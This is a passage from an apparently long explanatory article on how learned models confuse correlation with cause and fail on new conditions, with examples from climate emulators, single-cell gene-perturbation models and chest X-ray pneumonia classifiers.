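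With all the historical influences included, physics-based models warm the land by 0.90 degrees on average between 1981 and 2014, close to the 0.96 degrees in ERA5. When modellers give them the observed ocean but hold carbon dioxide and other outside influences at pre-industrial levels, they still warm the land by 0.60 degrees. So about two thirds of the land warming in these models comes through the warmer ocean, compared with almost none in ACE2-ERA5. The two experiments don't match exactly, because the physics-based runs also fix influences such as aerosols, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

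ACE2-ERA5's earlier results had not suggested this. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) had compared how well ACE2-ERA5, physics-based models and an earlier version of NeuralGCM reproduced observed regional trends. ACE2-ERA5 reproduced the rapid warming of the Arctic, and it was the most accurate of all the models on how much the air warmed at different heights outside the tropics. It did about equally well in years it had trained on and years it had not. Rucker and colleagues suggested at the time that having carbon dioxide as an input might be giving it an advantage over NeuralGCM, which lacks that input.

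The error is also limited to some quantities. Since 1981, a summer pattern of alternating northerly and southerly winds has strengthened over the North Atlantic and Europe. By one measure of this trend, physics-based models keep 69% of their response when outside influences are fixed, and ACE2-ERA5 keeps 68% when carbon dioxide is fixed. Both underestimate the trend, but the ocean accounts for nearly the same share of the response in each.

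The correlation between ocean temperature and carbon dioxide can't explain all of the results, though. ACE2.1-ERA5, which has no carbon dioxide input, hardly warmed the land over the historical period and cooled it in the 4-degree test. Training without that input should have tied all of the warming to the ocean and led the model to exaggerate the effect of a warmer ocean.

ACE2.1-ERA5's training on short steps is probably part of the reason. It learns to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead, and the period from 1981 to 2014 contains about 50,000 such steps. A warming of 0.96 degrees over that period averages roughly 0.00002 degrees per step, too little to affect the training loss much. Gavin Schmidt (2026) points out in *AI and climate modeling update* that an emulator trained on ERA5 will generally learn that the near future resembles the present. If the ocean suddenly becomes warmer,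 the emulator keeps the air close to its previous state, whereas a physics-based model warms it. But ArchesWeather also trains on short steps, predicting one day from the days before, and its land did warm, so the design of the network must matter too.

### Correct trends without their causes

Most of the AIMIP emulators reproduce the cooling of the stratosphere, the layer that starts roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up. This is probably an example of the opposite error, in which an emulator uses sea temperature as a substitute for gases missing from its inputs. Carbon dioxide in the stratosphere mainly radiates heat to space, so more of it cools the air. The loss of ozone, which absorbs sunlight, has also cooled the stratosphere.

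Zhang and Merlis (2025) tested that explanation in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*. They warmed the ocean uniformly by 2 degrees in three learned models (ACE2-ERA5, cBottle and a version of NeuralGCM) and in AM4, a physics-based model. Without extra carbon dioxide, the stratosphere should hardly change, and in AM4 it hardly did. It cooled markedly in NeuralGCM but little or not at all in ACE2-ERA5 and cBottle, so the substitution doesn't happen in every emulator.

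A regular wind cycle provided clearer evidence of memorising. High above the equator, the wind reverses direction roughly every 14 months, so a full cycle takes a little over two years. Waves rising from below drive these reversals, and sea temperature does not set their timing. An emulator given only ocean conditions therefore has no sound basis for predicting the cycle's phase in, say, March 1992.

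cBottle-1.3 appeared to do so anyway. From 1980 to 2014, the correlation between its equatorial wind and the wind in ERA5 was 0.98 in each of its five runs. From 2015 to 2024 it was −0.1, which means that the match had vanished. cBottle generates each snapshot of the atmosphere separately from the monthly sea temperatures and the date, so it has no memory that could carry a cycle forward. Baxter and colleagues conclude that it had linked the pattern of sea temperatures in each training month to the stratospheric wind of that month. There are only 432 months between 1979 and 2014, and no two have quite the same ocean. The ocean had thus become another clock, one that the organisers could not remove without removing the main input.

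cBottle did much better on land temperature, which the ocean influences. After removing the long-term trend, Baxter and colleagues compared the emulator's year-to-year changes in land temperature with ERA5. The correlation was 0.78 in the training years and 0.87 in the test years, even though the emulator's land was too cold on average. In the training years cBottle appeared skilful at both the wind cycle and land temperature, but it had memorised the first and learned a relation for the second that still held in the test years.

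None of the other emulators produced a regular cycle in either period, possibly because their vertical resolution was coarse. AIMIP required only two levels in the stratosphere. By the usual measures, cBottle would have ranked first at reproducing the cycle in the training period, although its match depended on the least useful information.

### Rainfall, land warming and hybrid models

Rainfall responded to the warmer ocean much as physics-based models predict. In Zhang and Merlis's experiment, all three learned models increased global rainfall by roughly the 3% per degree that physics-based models typically give. ACE2-ERA5 and NeuralGCM also made wet regions wetter and many dry regions drier, as AM4 did. (cBottle does not output evaporation, which that comparison requires.)

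Zhang and Merlis suggest that the present climate already contains the relations the emulators need for a warmer ocean. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree it warms, and moister air produces more rain. ERA5 includes warm and cool days in every season, so the emulators had plenty of examples of both relations, which still hold when the ocean is warmer.

Even here, some of the agreement comes from errors that cancel. Heavy tropical rain now begins when the vapour in the air above a place would form a layer of water about 50 mm deep. This threshold should rise in a warmer climate, because the air can hold more vapour before it becomes saturated. It rose by about 10 mm in NeuralGCM, much as in AM4, but by less in the other two learned models, which tends to give them too much rain. In the moistest air, however, rain increased too little in all three learned models.

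Of the three emulators, only NeuralGCM produced the extra warming over land. It is a hybrid model in which a dynamical core solves the physical equations for the large-scale motion of the air, and a neural network supplies the effects of clouds, rain, radiation and other processes. The core can carry heat from the ocean to the upper air over land even if the training data contained no similar case. Zhang and Merlis think this is why NeuralGCM's upper-level winds and temperatures changed consistently with each other, unlike those in cBottle and ACE2-ERA5.

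This partly reverses the ranking from the historical record. Rucker and colleagues had found that ACE2-ERA5 matched several observed trends better than NeuralGCM, and they concluded that a dynamical core does not necessarily help. With a warmer ocean, NeuralGCM's dynamical core helped a great deal. Someone choosing between the two by their fit to past trends could easily have picked ACE2-ERA5, which cools much of the land when the ocean warms.

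The hybrid model NeuralGCM exaggerated the cooling of the stratosphere and underestimated the warming near the poles. It became unstable with one set of warmed sea temperatures, and Zhang and Merlis had to switch to another. *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (Gan Zhang, 2026) reports that a version with improved rainfall warmed only a third as fast as ERA5 when given observed sea temperatures for 1989 to 2019. So not every version performs as well as the AIMIP entry.

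The learned models that Gan Zhang ran also don't track soil moisture. Wet soil cools the air by evaporation for weeks after rain, and dry soil lets it heat up. In ERA5, summer evaporation over land is weakly correlated with rain that fell 14 to 30 days earlier. In ACE2-ERA5, two related emulators and NeuralGCM, the correlation is only about a fifth as strong. A model can therefore simulate average temperatures realistically and still be unreliable on how a drought worsens a heatwave.

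### New combinations within the familiar range

An emulator is more likely to handle a new climate correctly if the individual values in that climate resemble those it was trained on. Zhang and Merlis found an example in cBottle. When they warmed the whole ocean by 2 degrees, the simulated Earth absorbed more extra sunlight than it gave off in extra heat to space. If the ocean could respond, this imbalance would cause runaway warming. When they warmed only one patch of ocean at a time, the extra heat given off exceeded the extra sunlight absorbed, as it normally does, and the climate was stable. The record includes patches of warm water from every El Niño, but it has no period when the ocean was 2 degrees warmer everywhere.

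Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, used this distinction by choosing a climate that is different but not extreme, that of 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit distributed sunlight differently over the seasons. Their emulator simulates the ocean instead of the air. They trained it on a physics-based model's simulation of the climate before industrialisation, then gave it the sunlight, winds and surface heating from the same model's simulation of the older climate. In any region, at most 0.01% of the older temperatures and salinities lay outside the range of the training simulation, compared with up to 0.7% in a simulation with rising carbon dioxide.

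The emulator got the pattern of the change right but underestimated its size. For the difference between spring and autumn temperatures in the upper Pacific, its correlation with the physics-based result was 0.87, but the change was only 66% as strong as it should have been. Two simpler methods, which infer the ocean's current state from the surface inputs without using its previous state, reached correlations of only 0.13 and 0.27, so the emulator had evidently learned something about how the ocean evolves.

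More training did not help. The emulator's response to the older climate got worse late in training, so Subel and Zanna took their results from an earlier stage. They report that simulating average conditions well in the training climate did not guarantee a good response to a new one. The emulator also did not have to predict the winds and heating, which is the harder half of the problem, because the physics-based simulation supplied them.

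### Agreement within and between emulators

Each AIMIP group ran its emulator five times. For most emulators, the spread between runs in the long-term averages was small compared with the errors, though it grew with height in the atmosphere. Users who read that spread as a measure of confidence could therefore be overconfident. The spread was small because of how the groups produced the runs. ACE2.1-ERA5, ArchesWeather and DLESyM, for example, used the same weights each time and started from slightly different days in 1978. That changes the weather in each run, but the differences largely average out over decades. If the weights misrepresent how the ocean affects land, all five runs share that error, so the spread can't reveal it.

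cBottle-1.3 had a larger spread. Its developers had built the five runs from sets of weights saved at different points in training, combined with different ways of sampling. Varying the random seed alone made little difference to the related version that Zhang and Merlis tested. They repeated their experiment with two other seeds, and the results were consistent with the first.

A wide spread between runs isn't necessarily a good measure of uncertainty either. Trends varied somewhat more between runs of a single emulator than between runs of a single physics-based model, most of all in the two ArchesWeather models. In those two, land temperature jumped abruptly at a random time between 1981 and 1994, with the jump starting in the stratosphere. The timing of the jump affected each run's trend, so much of the spread in these two models reflects a malfunction.

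The disagreement between emulators is more informative. Baxter and colleagues pooled all the runs and took the range containing the middle 90%. For land warming from 1981 to 2014, this range was −0.28 to 1.18 degrees in the AIMIP emulators and 0.63 to 1.06 degrees in physics-based models. The emulators disagreed even more in the warmer-ocean tests than under historical conditions. Comparing several emulators would have given users good reason to distrust them, but the five runs from any one emulator were similar.

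Different emulators can make the same errors because they all learn from ERA5. Most of them simulate stratospheric cooling that has no cause. One index of the summer wind trend over Europe was also weaker than in ERA5 in every run of every emulator, even though the trend was in the training data. Physics-based models underestimate it as well, so comparing the emulators with them would not have exposed the error.

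Five runs of Subel and Zanna's ocean emulator, given the same surface conditions every year, differed in their average response by no more than 0.000006 degrees. The physics-based model's response varied by up to 0.045 degrees between 25-year periods, partly because its simulation had varying weather and the emulator's did not. Even so, the close agreement among the emulator's runs gave no sign that its seasonal response was a third too weak.

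### Training on an ocean that never existed

If the trouble comes from two causes that rose together, the obvious remedy is data in which they vary separately. Observations don't include such data, but a physics-based model can generate it. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, generated it with SHiELD, a model from the same US laboratory as GFDL-CM4. Their earlier emulator of SHiELD had also predicted cooler land under a warmer ocean. It was trained entirely on simulations, so flaws in ERA5 could not have caused the error.

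The researchers ran nine five-year simulations in which the ocean warmed steadily by 1 degree a year. Every 30 days they set the carbon dioxide concentration to a new value,

concentration = 2ⁿ · X₀

with n drawn at random between −2 and 2. The central level X₀ was the concentration of 1997 in three of the runs, twice that in another three and four times that in the rest. The gas therefore jumped between a quarter and 16 times its 1997 level while the ocean warmed at its own pace. For the T = aS + bC example, 45 years of such data would reduce the uncertainty in the effect of a 4-degree warming from about 2.7 degrees to about 0.1.

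Clark and colleagues mixed these runs with ordinary historical simulations and simulations of stable climates at several levels of carbon dioxide. In the 4-degree test, the new emulator's map of warming over land and sea differed from SHiELD's by only 0.22 degrees (root mean square). A version with the same design and amount of training data, but without the random runs, achieved only part of this improvement over the old emulator. The variety of the training data mattered more than the amount, since the new emulator used 90 simulated years and its predecessor used about 132.

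The new emulator also passed the reverse test, in which carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples while the ocean is still cool. An older emulator, trained only on climates in which the ocean had already adjusted to the carbon dioxide, heated the lower atmosphere to its final temperature within about 90 days, long before the ocean could have warmed. The new emulator warmed at nearly the same gradual pace as SHiELD.

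This shows that a neural network can learn the two effects separately, but not that it is right about the real climate, because SHiELD supplied both the training data and the answers used to test it. SHiELD has errors, and its emulators reproduce them. Gan Zhang found that SHiELD produces between 1.2 and 3.2 times as many hot days over land as ERA5, depending on the temperature threshold, and that the new emulator matches SHiELD's count to within 1.4%. The new emulator still has no soil moisture. In one of four 1,000-year simulations, its climate shifted abruptly after about five centuries, and Clark and colleagues do not yet know why.

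Schmidt says emulators in general "are learning correlations which they assume persist". The rainfall results suggest that this can be enough when the correlations do persist, as those between heat, moisture and rain do. For cases where they don't, he describes a proposal from a workshop in late 2026 that goes further than varying carbon dioxide. Unpublished results presented there suggest training atmospheric emulators on ocean temperatures with complex, nearly random patterns. Such oceans are physically impossible, but they would contain many sudden changes, so an emulator could no longer do well by leaving the air unchanged. They would also break the links between different parts of the ocean, which the steady warming in Clark and colleagues' runs left in place. Producing the data would mean running physics-based models very differently from how they are run now, which Schmidt considers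 feasible.

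## Cell models asked what happens when a gene is switched off

Clark and colleagues had to create their artificial oceans inside a physics-based model, but cell biologists can intervene on the real system. They silence or boost a chosen gene in living cells and measure how the activity of the other genes changes. Several groups have trained networks to predict the results of these experiments so that biologists don't have to run them all.

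A gene is active when the cell makes RNA copies of it, and single-cell sequencing counts each gene's copies in thousands of individual cells. Developers have used counts from millions of mostly undisturbed cells to train foundation models such as scGPT and scFoundation. These models learn to predict the activity of some genes from that of others, much as a language model learns to fill in missing words. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes how a user can set a gene's activity to zero in the input and see what the model predicts for the other genes. The user wants to know what would happen if the gene were switched off, but the model has mostly learned what cells look like when the gene happens to be inactive.

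### Two genes that rise and fall together

Suppose the activities of genes A and B, measured as deviations from their averages, each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A model trained on undisturbed cells learns that B is on average 0.8 times A. In a cell where A is −3, it predicts that B is −2.4. At least three different circuits would produce these data.

| Circuit | Equations | Change in B when someone lowers A by 3 |
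|---|---|---|
| A controls B | B = 0.8 · A + noise | −2.4 |
| B controls A | A = 0.8 · B + noise | 0 |
| A third gene R controls both | A = R + noise, B = R + noise | 0 |

If the noise has a variance of 0.36 in the first two circuits and 0.2 in the third, R has a variance of 0.8, and everything is normally distributed, then A and B have the same joint distribution in all three. Measuring undisturbed cells therefore can't distinguish the circuits, however many cells are measured. Silencing A distinguishes the first circuit from the other two, and silencing B distinguishes the second from the third.

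Measuring R would also help, because in the third circuit A and B are unrelated among cells with the same R. But much of the control in a cell happens through proteins and chemical signals that RNA counts don't measure.

Developers therefore usually fine-tune their models on data from Perturb-seq experiments, which alter many genes, typically one per cell, and then sequence the cells. These data include interventions, but not on the gene in question. Pretraining on undisturbed cells is supposed to teach the model how genes relate, so that it can use the results for other genes to predict the effect of altering a new one.

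### Seven models against simple arithmetic

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other deep learning models, GEARS and CPA, with deliberately crude rules. scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not designed to predict the effects of gene perturbations, so the researchers added a linear layer that converts their internal representations into gene activity.

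The first test concerned pairs of genes. In an earlier experiment on K562 cells, a human leukaemia line, biologists had boosted 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models could learn from all the single genes and half of the pairs, and had to predict the other 62 pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated this with five random splits. One simple rule, "no change", predicts the activity of undisturbed cells. Another, the additive model, adds up the two single effects:

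predicted activity = (activity with A boosted) + (activity with B boosted) − (activity in undisturbed cells)

Activity is on a logarithmic scale, so if boosting A doubles a gene's activity and boosting B triples it, the additive model predicts a sixfold rise. The error was the square root of the summed squared differences between predicted and measured activity over the 1,000 most active genes.

All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive model, which uses no data on pairs. The result held for other selections of genes. It also held for "Pearson delta", the correlation between predicted and observed changes, which ignores whether the predicted changes are too large or too small overall.

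The additive model can't predict interactions, which are cases where a pair of genes has more or less effect than the two genes' separate effects would suggest. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. Deep learning models could have improved on the additive model by finding these, but none did so better than "no change". That rule in effect predicts that any two effects cancel, so it flags the measured genes with the largest expected response as interactions. The deep learning models also mostly predicted that effects would dampen each other. They rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and were seldom right when they did.

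For most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT did not vary with the perturbation. The predictions of GEARS and scFoundation varied considerably less than the measurements did.

The second test concerned single genes that were not perturbed in the training data, using three datasets in which biologists had silenced genes in K562 cells or in RPE1, a line of retinal cells. The simplest rival was the average over all training perturbations, which gives the same prediction for every gene. The other was a linear model:

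Y ≈ G · W · Pᵀ + b

Y holds the measured activities, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each perturbation, and b is the average over the perturbations. G describes each measured gene by ten numbers and P each silenced gene by ten more, so the matrix W that links them has only 100 entries. For a gene that nobody has silenced, P comes from the way its own activity varies across the other experiments. Neither GEARS nor scGPT consistently beat the linear model or even the average. (The researchers left out CPA, which is not designed for unseen genes, and scFoundation, because these datasets lack most of the genes it requires.)

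They then used the linear model to compare kinds of training data. With gene descriptions taken from scGPT or scFoundation, it beat the average but did not consistently beat the version that used only the training experiments. When P came from silencing experiments in the other cell line, it consistently beat every other method. Pretraining on interventions thus clearly helped more than pretraining on undisturbed cells, which helped little. *Deep learning-based predictions of gene perturbation effects*, the study's preprint, had suggested that observational pretraining data were part of the problem.

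In that comparison, the linear model could take P from the other cell line only if the same gene had been silenced there. A gene "unseen" in RPE1 cells had therefore been silenced in K562 cells, and the model had to carry over a known effect. Its advantage shows that effects transfer between cell types, but not that a model can learn about some genes from experiments on others.

To make sure they had run the deep learning models properly, the researchers asked the original developers to check their code. A fix from CPA's developers made CPA's results worse. The researchers did limit fine-tuning to three days, which gave scFoundation only five passes through the data, and they used only four datasets. But other groups have reached similar conclusions. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, report a simple baseline that outperforms the best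 deep learning models, and *Systema* found simple averages comparable to CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets.

### The dispute over error measures

The earlier successes depended partly on comparisons with weak baselines. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared its single-gene predictions with those of CPA, a "no change" baseline and a rule that spreads effects along an inferred gene network. It did not include the average of the other perturbations, which is much harder to beat.

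Predicting the average effect is hard to beat because many perturbations share some of their effects. Silencing almost any important gene can stress a cell or stop it dividing, and either changes the activity of many other genes. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) measures this shared part by the cosine similarity between each perturbation's effect and the average effect. Suppose every effect is the sum of a shared part and a specific part, equal in size and at right angles, and the specific parts cancel out in the average. The average then has a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with every single effect, although it contains no information about which gene was silenced. A high correlation with the observed changes is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about a particular gene.

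Defenders of the models object that the usual measures can also hide real skill. Suppose the specific part of an effect is scaled to length 1, and a model's guess at it also has length 1 and a correlation of ρ with the truth. The guess has a squared error of 2 − 2ρ. Predicting the average means guessing zero for this part, which gives an error of 1, so the model has a lower error only if ρ is above 0.5. At 0.4, the model has useful information about which genes respond, but its squared error is 1.2. Shrinking its guess to 40% of that length would cut the error to 0.84, which is lower than the average's.

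*PerturBench* (2024) criticised several benchmarks, including the preprint by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, for relying on squared error alone. The published version of that preprint partly addresses the criticism, because its models also did no better on Pearson delta, which ignores overall size. But Pearson delta still rewards the shared part, so a model with some skill on the specific part could lose on both measures.

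Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026) reports a rebuttal arguing that the benchmark's measures are miscalibrated. The word has a different meaning here, where a measure is well calibrated if an excellent prediction, such as a repeat of the same experiment, scores clearly better than an uninformative one. A measure can fail this test when there are thousands of genes and the counts are noisy. Huber's group at EMBL concedes in its 2025 slides that noise can dominate when all genes are scored. But scoring only the most affected genes leaves out every gene that should have stayed the same. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites newer benchmarks with measures on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out".

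### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, tried to settle such questions with a public competition. For the first round, in 2025, it silenced 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, released some of the results for training and asked for predictions of the rest. Its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes three measures used to score the predictions. The first measured whether the predicted effect of silencing a gene was closer to the true effect than to the effects of silencing other genes. The second measured whether the predictions identified the right set of affected genes, and the third was the mean absolute error over all genes.

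Almost every model did worse than the baseline on absolute error. Models improved significantly on the other two measures, but part of the gain came from how they were scored. They lost no points for falling below the baseline on absolute error, and they could raise their score for telling genes apart by exaggerating all predicted effects. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that suitably transformed random data sometimes scored better than the top models. The winning team, from BioMap Research, combined a pretrained network with plain statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training experiments. A regression model first described in 1970 came 15th, according to *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) by Turbine, the company that entered it.

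The 2026 round tested models on new cell types instead of new genes. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), teams received only undisturbed cells from six cell lines, three of them reserved for the final test, and a list of genes to silence. They could train on any other data. Six measures counted towards the final ranking.

The effects of silencing most of the test genes had already been measured in other cells. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese account of the results, reports that of the 300 genes in the final test, 277 appear in public silencing data for K562 cells and 298 in data for two other lines. At least the top five teams started from these measured effects and adjusted them to the new cells. Similarly, GraphCast seems to have forecast the Dubai storm by drawing on storms like it elsewhere.

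The sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.4399. Illumina (2026) credits its own atlas of perturbation experiments, which covers more than 200 cell lines. Second place, at 0.3348, went to two independent researchers who cleaned and combined 222 public datasets and used no pretrained foundation model. Xaira Therapeutics came third with 0.3263. It had a foundation model trained on over 37 million cells, largely from perturbation experiments, but it combined that model's output with measured effects and corrected the result statistically. We can't tell from the ranking how much Illumina's atlas helped and how much its methods did, but nothing in the ranking suggests that a large pretrained network is enough.

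According to Arc's analysis, as DeepTech reports it, the models had learned what cell types have in common but missed much of what distinguishes them. When biologists silenced the same gene in different cell lines, the measured effects had a similarity of 0.55, while the effects predicted by the ten best models in the validation phase had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said the models so far add little to a real measurement from another cell line. The models also did clearly worse on a brain tumour line, U-87MG, where silencing a gene typically changed 102 others, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two test lines.

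### A model that beats the average

The best result so far for deep learning came in December 2026. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) describe a language model from Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania. They trained it on 564 million cell profiles and fine-tuned it on 15,905 perturbations in 235 cell lines. The model predicts only how each effect differs from the average effect, so relearning what the effects have in common doesn't improve its predictions.

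Wang and colleagues tested CellGemma in 32 held-out settings. They calculated the correlation between predicted and measured changes as a percentage of what repeat experiments suggest is achievable, which addresses the complaint about calibration fairly directly. CellGemma reached 49%, compared with 33% for the average and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

The overall figure flatters its performance on genes, because many of the settings involve drugs. The unscaled correlations for genes never silenced in training were these:

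| Cell line | CellGemma | Average |
|---|---|---|
| HepG2 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Jurkat | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| K562 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| RPE1 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Stem cells from the 2025 Challenge | 0.16 | 0.11 |

CellGemma's lead averages about 0.18 for drugs and 0.09 for genes across all the settings. The main comparison for pairs of genes also leaves out the additive model, which had beaten all seven models in 2025. But CellGemma was ahead in all 32 settings, so the claim that deep learning can't beat the average on this task no longer holds.

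A better correlation does not guarantee that the predictions can replace experiments. *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes* tested four earlier models, including Arc's State, by feeding their predictions to algorithms that infer which genes control which others. The three models from before 2025 did not significantly outperform a sparse linear regression. Exaggerated effects matter here because they can make a gene appear to cause changes it hardly influences.

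### Whether the predictions show doubt

The measures in the 2025 benchmark and the first Challenge scored only the predicted gene activities. Teams earned no credit for estimating their uncertainty well, so they had no reason to report how much to trust their predictions.

Some models generate many individual cells for each silenced gene. The spread between these cells is meant to show how real cells differ in their response, not how uncertain the model is. A 20% fall in a gene's average activity can mean that every cell changed a little or that a few changed a lot, and the simulated cells are supposed to show which. A model can get the average wrong and still produce a realistic spread around it.

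The errors look like findings. When a model defaults to predicting "no change" for an unfamiliar gene, its output is the same as it would be if there were good evidence that the gene does nothing, so a biologist could easily mistake it for a negative result. This is the drift towards a constant answer that Kang and colleagues observed. Other models predict too many changes. In the validation phase of the 2026 Challenge, silencing a gene typically changed the activity of 22 to 44 others, but Illumina's winning model predicted a median of about 500. All of the top ten models also made cell types too similar, so comparing them would not have exposed that error.

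Some models estimate their own uncertainty, such as *GPerturb*, which uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives a spread with every prediction. In its test on 131 pairs of genes, it predicted average responses about as well as GEARS. Unlike GEARS, it can't predict combinations absent from its training data, so it gives no spread for the cases where a warning would be most useful. The benchmarks and the Challenge don't show whether any of the other models could give an informative warning about an unseen gene or cell type.

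### What experiments can and cannot supply

Here researchers change the conditions deliberately, know which gene they altered and can record the outcome. A biologist who doubts a prediction can often test it by silencing the gene, whereas climate scientists can't warm the real ocean by 4 degrees to check an emulator. Wang and colleagues tested predictions about drugs in a similar way. They used CellGemma to screen 15,000 compounds for ones that would make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein called GPNMB, which engineered immune cells can attack. In the laboratory, some compounds absent from the training data did raise GPNMB and helped the immune cells kill the tumour cells, though the effects varied between cell lines.

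Humans have only about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, so experiments could in principle test each one in a common cell line. But those genes form about 200 million pairs, and each pair may act differently in each type of cell. Many cell types are also hard to experiment on. Arc Institute notes that some are rare, some do not multiply outside the body, and some diseased cells change once they are in a dish. For those cells, a model has to rely on experiments on other cells, and biologists have few ways to check whether the effects carry over.

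## Chest X-ray classifiers moved to another hospital

A hospital that buys a classifier trained on another hospital's X-rays is in a similar position to a researcher who uses a cell model on a new type of cell. Pneumonia looks much the same in both hospitals, but their machines, patients and staff working habits differ in ways that affect the images.

### A pneumonia classifier in three hospital systems

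*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports one of the first large tests of chest X-ray classifiers at a new hospital. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

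The researchers trained a convolutional network with about 7 million weights and measured its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
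| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital did significantly worse at the other. They also scored lower in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the difference could be due to chance.

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test, but within each hospital it did only about as well as the network trained on that hospital alone. The pooled test also compares patients across hospitals, such as a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without. A network can rank most of those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Scoring each patient only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

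A network trained to recognise the source hospital correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that staff place on the patient to mark left or right, which often differs between hospitals. The token wasn't necessary, though. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 patches, about 36 patches per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

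Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Another network correctly identified whether each of the 6,254 Mount Sinai test images came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% for inpatients and 32.8% in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only later, when they looked through the images.

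### How the hospital becomes a predictor

Suppose a network trains on X-rays from two hospitals:

| Hospital | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia | Pneumonia rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| B | 100 | 2,400 | 4% |

A rule can give every image from hospital A a high score and every image from hospital B a low one without using any information about the lungs. Because A has 80% of the pneumonia cases and only 20% of the other images, the rule's AUC is (1 + 0.8 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.8. At a third hospital, C, every image gets the same score, so the AUC is 0.5.

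The hospital also affects the probabilities that a better network reports. Suppose a shadow is six times as common in X-rays with pneumonia as in those without. At A, the odds of pneumonia before looking at the image are 400 to 600, and the shadow raises them to 4 to 1, or 80%. At B, the odds start at 100 to 2,400, and the shadow raises them to 1 to 4, or 20%. A network that recognises the hospital and reports these two figures is perfectly calibrated on held-out images from A and B.

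Suppose pneumonia is as rare at C as at B, but C uses the same make of scanner as A. For an image with the shadow, the network outputs 80%, when the correct probability is 20%. The shadow is as informative at C as anywhere else, but the network has applied A's pneumonia rate to C's patients, and nothing in its output shows this.

To test this mechanism, Zech and colleagues created five datasets, taking 10,000 patients from each of the two large hospitals every time. They varied the pneumonia rate at each hospital across the datasets but kept the overall rate at 5%.

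| Rate at NIH | Rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on both, pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more the hospitals differed, the better the network did on held-out images from them, and the more that score overstated its performance in Indiana. Of the five networks, the one with the highest held-out score did worst in Indiana, although the small number of cases there makes the exact order uncertain.

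The original networks' predicted probabilities were also inaccurate at the other hospital. A calibration plot shows the observed rate of disease against the predicted probability, and its slope should be 1. For the network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at the NIH, the slope was 0.047, so when the predicted probability rose by 10 percentage points, the actual rate rose by only about half a point. In the opposite direction, the slope was 10.4. The difference in pneumonia rates probably explains much of this, since a network trained where a third of the images are positive will greatly overestimate the probability of pneumonia where only one in 80 is.

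### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) pointed out that the training data often came from two sources, one with only positive images and one with only negative ones. Any difference between the sources then predicts the disease perfectly.

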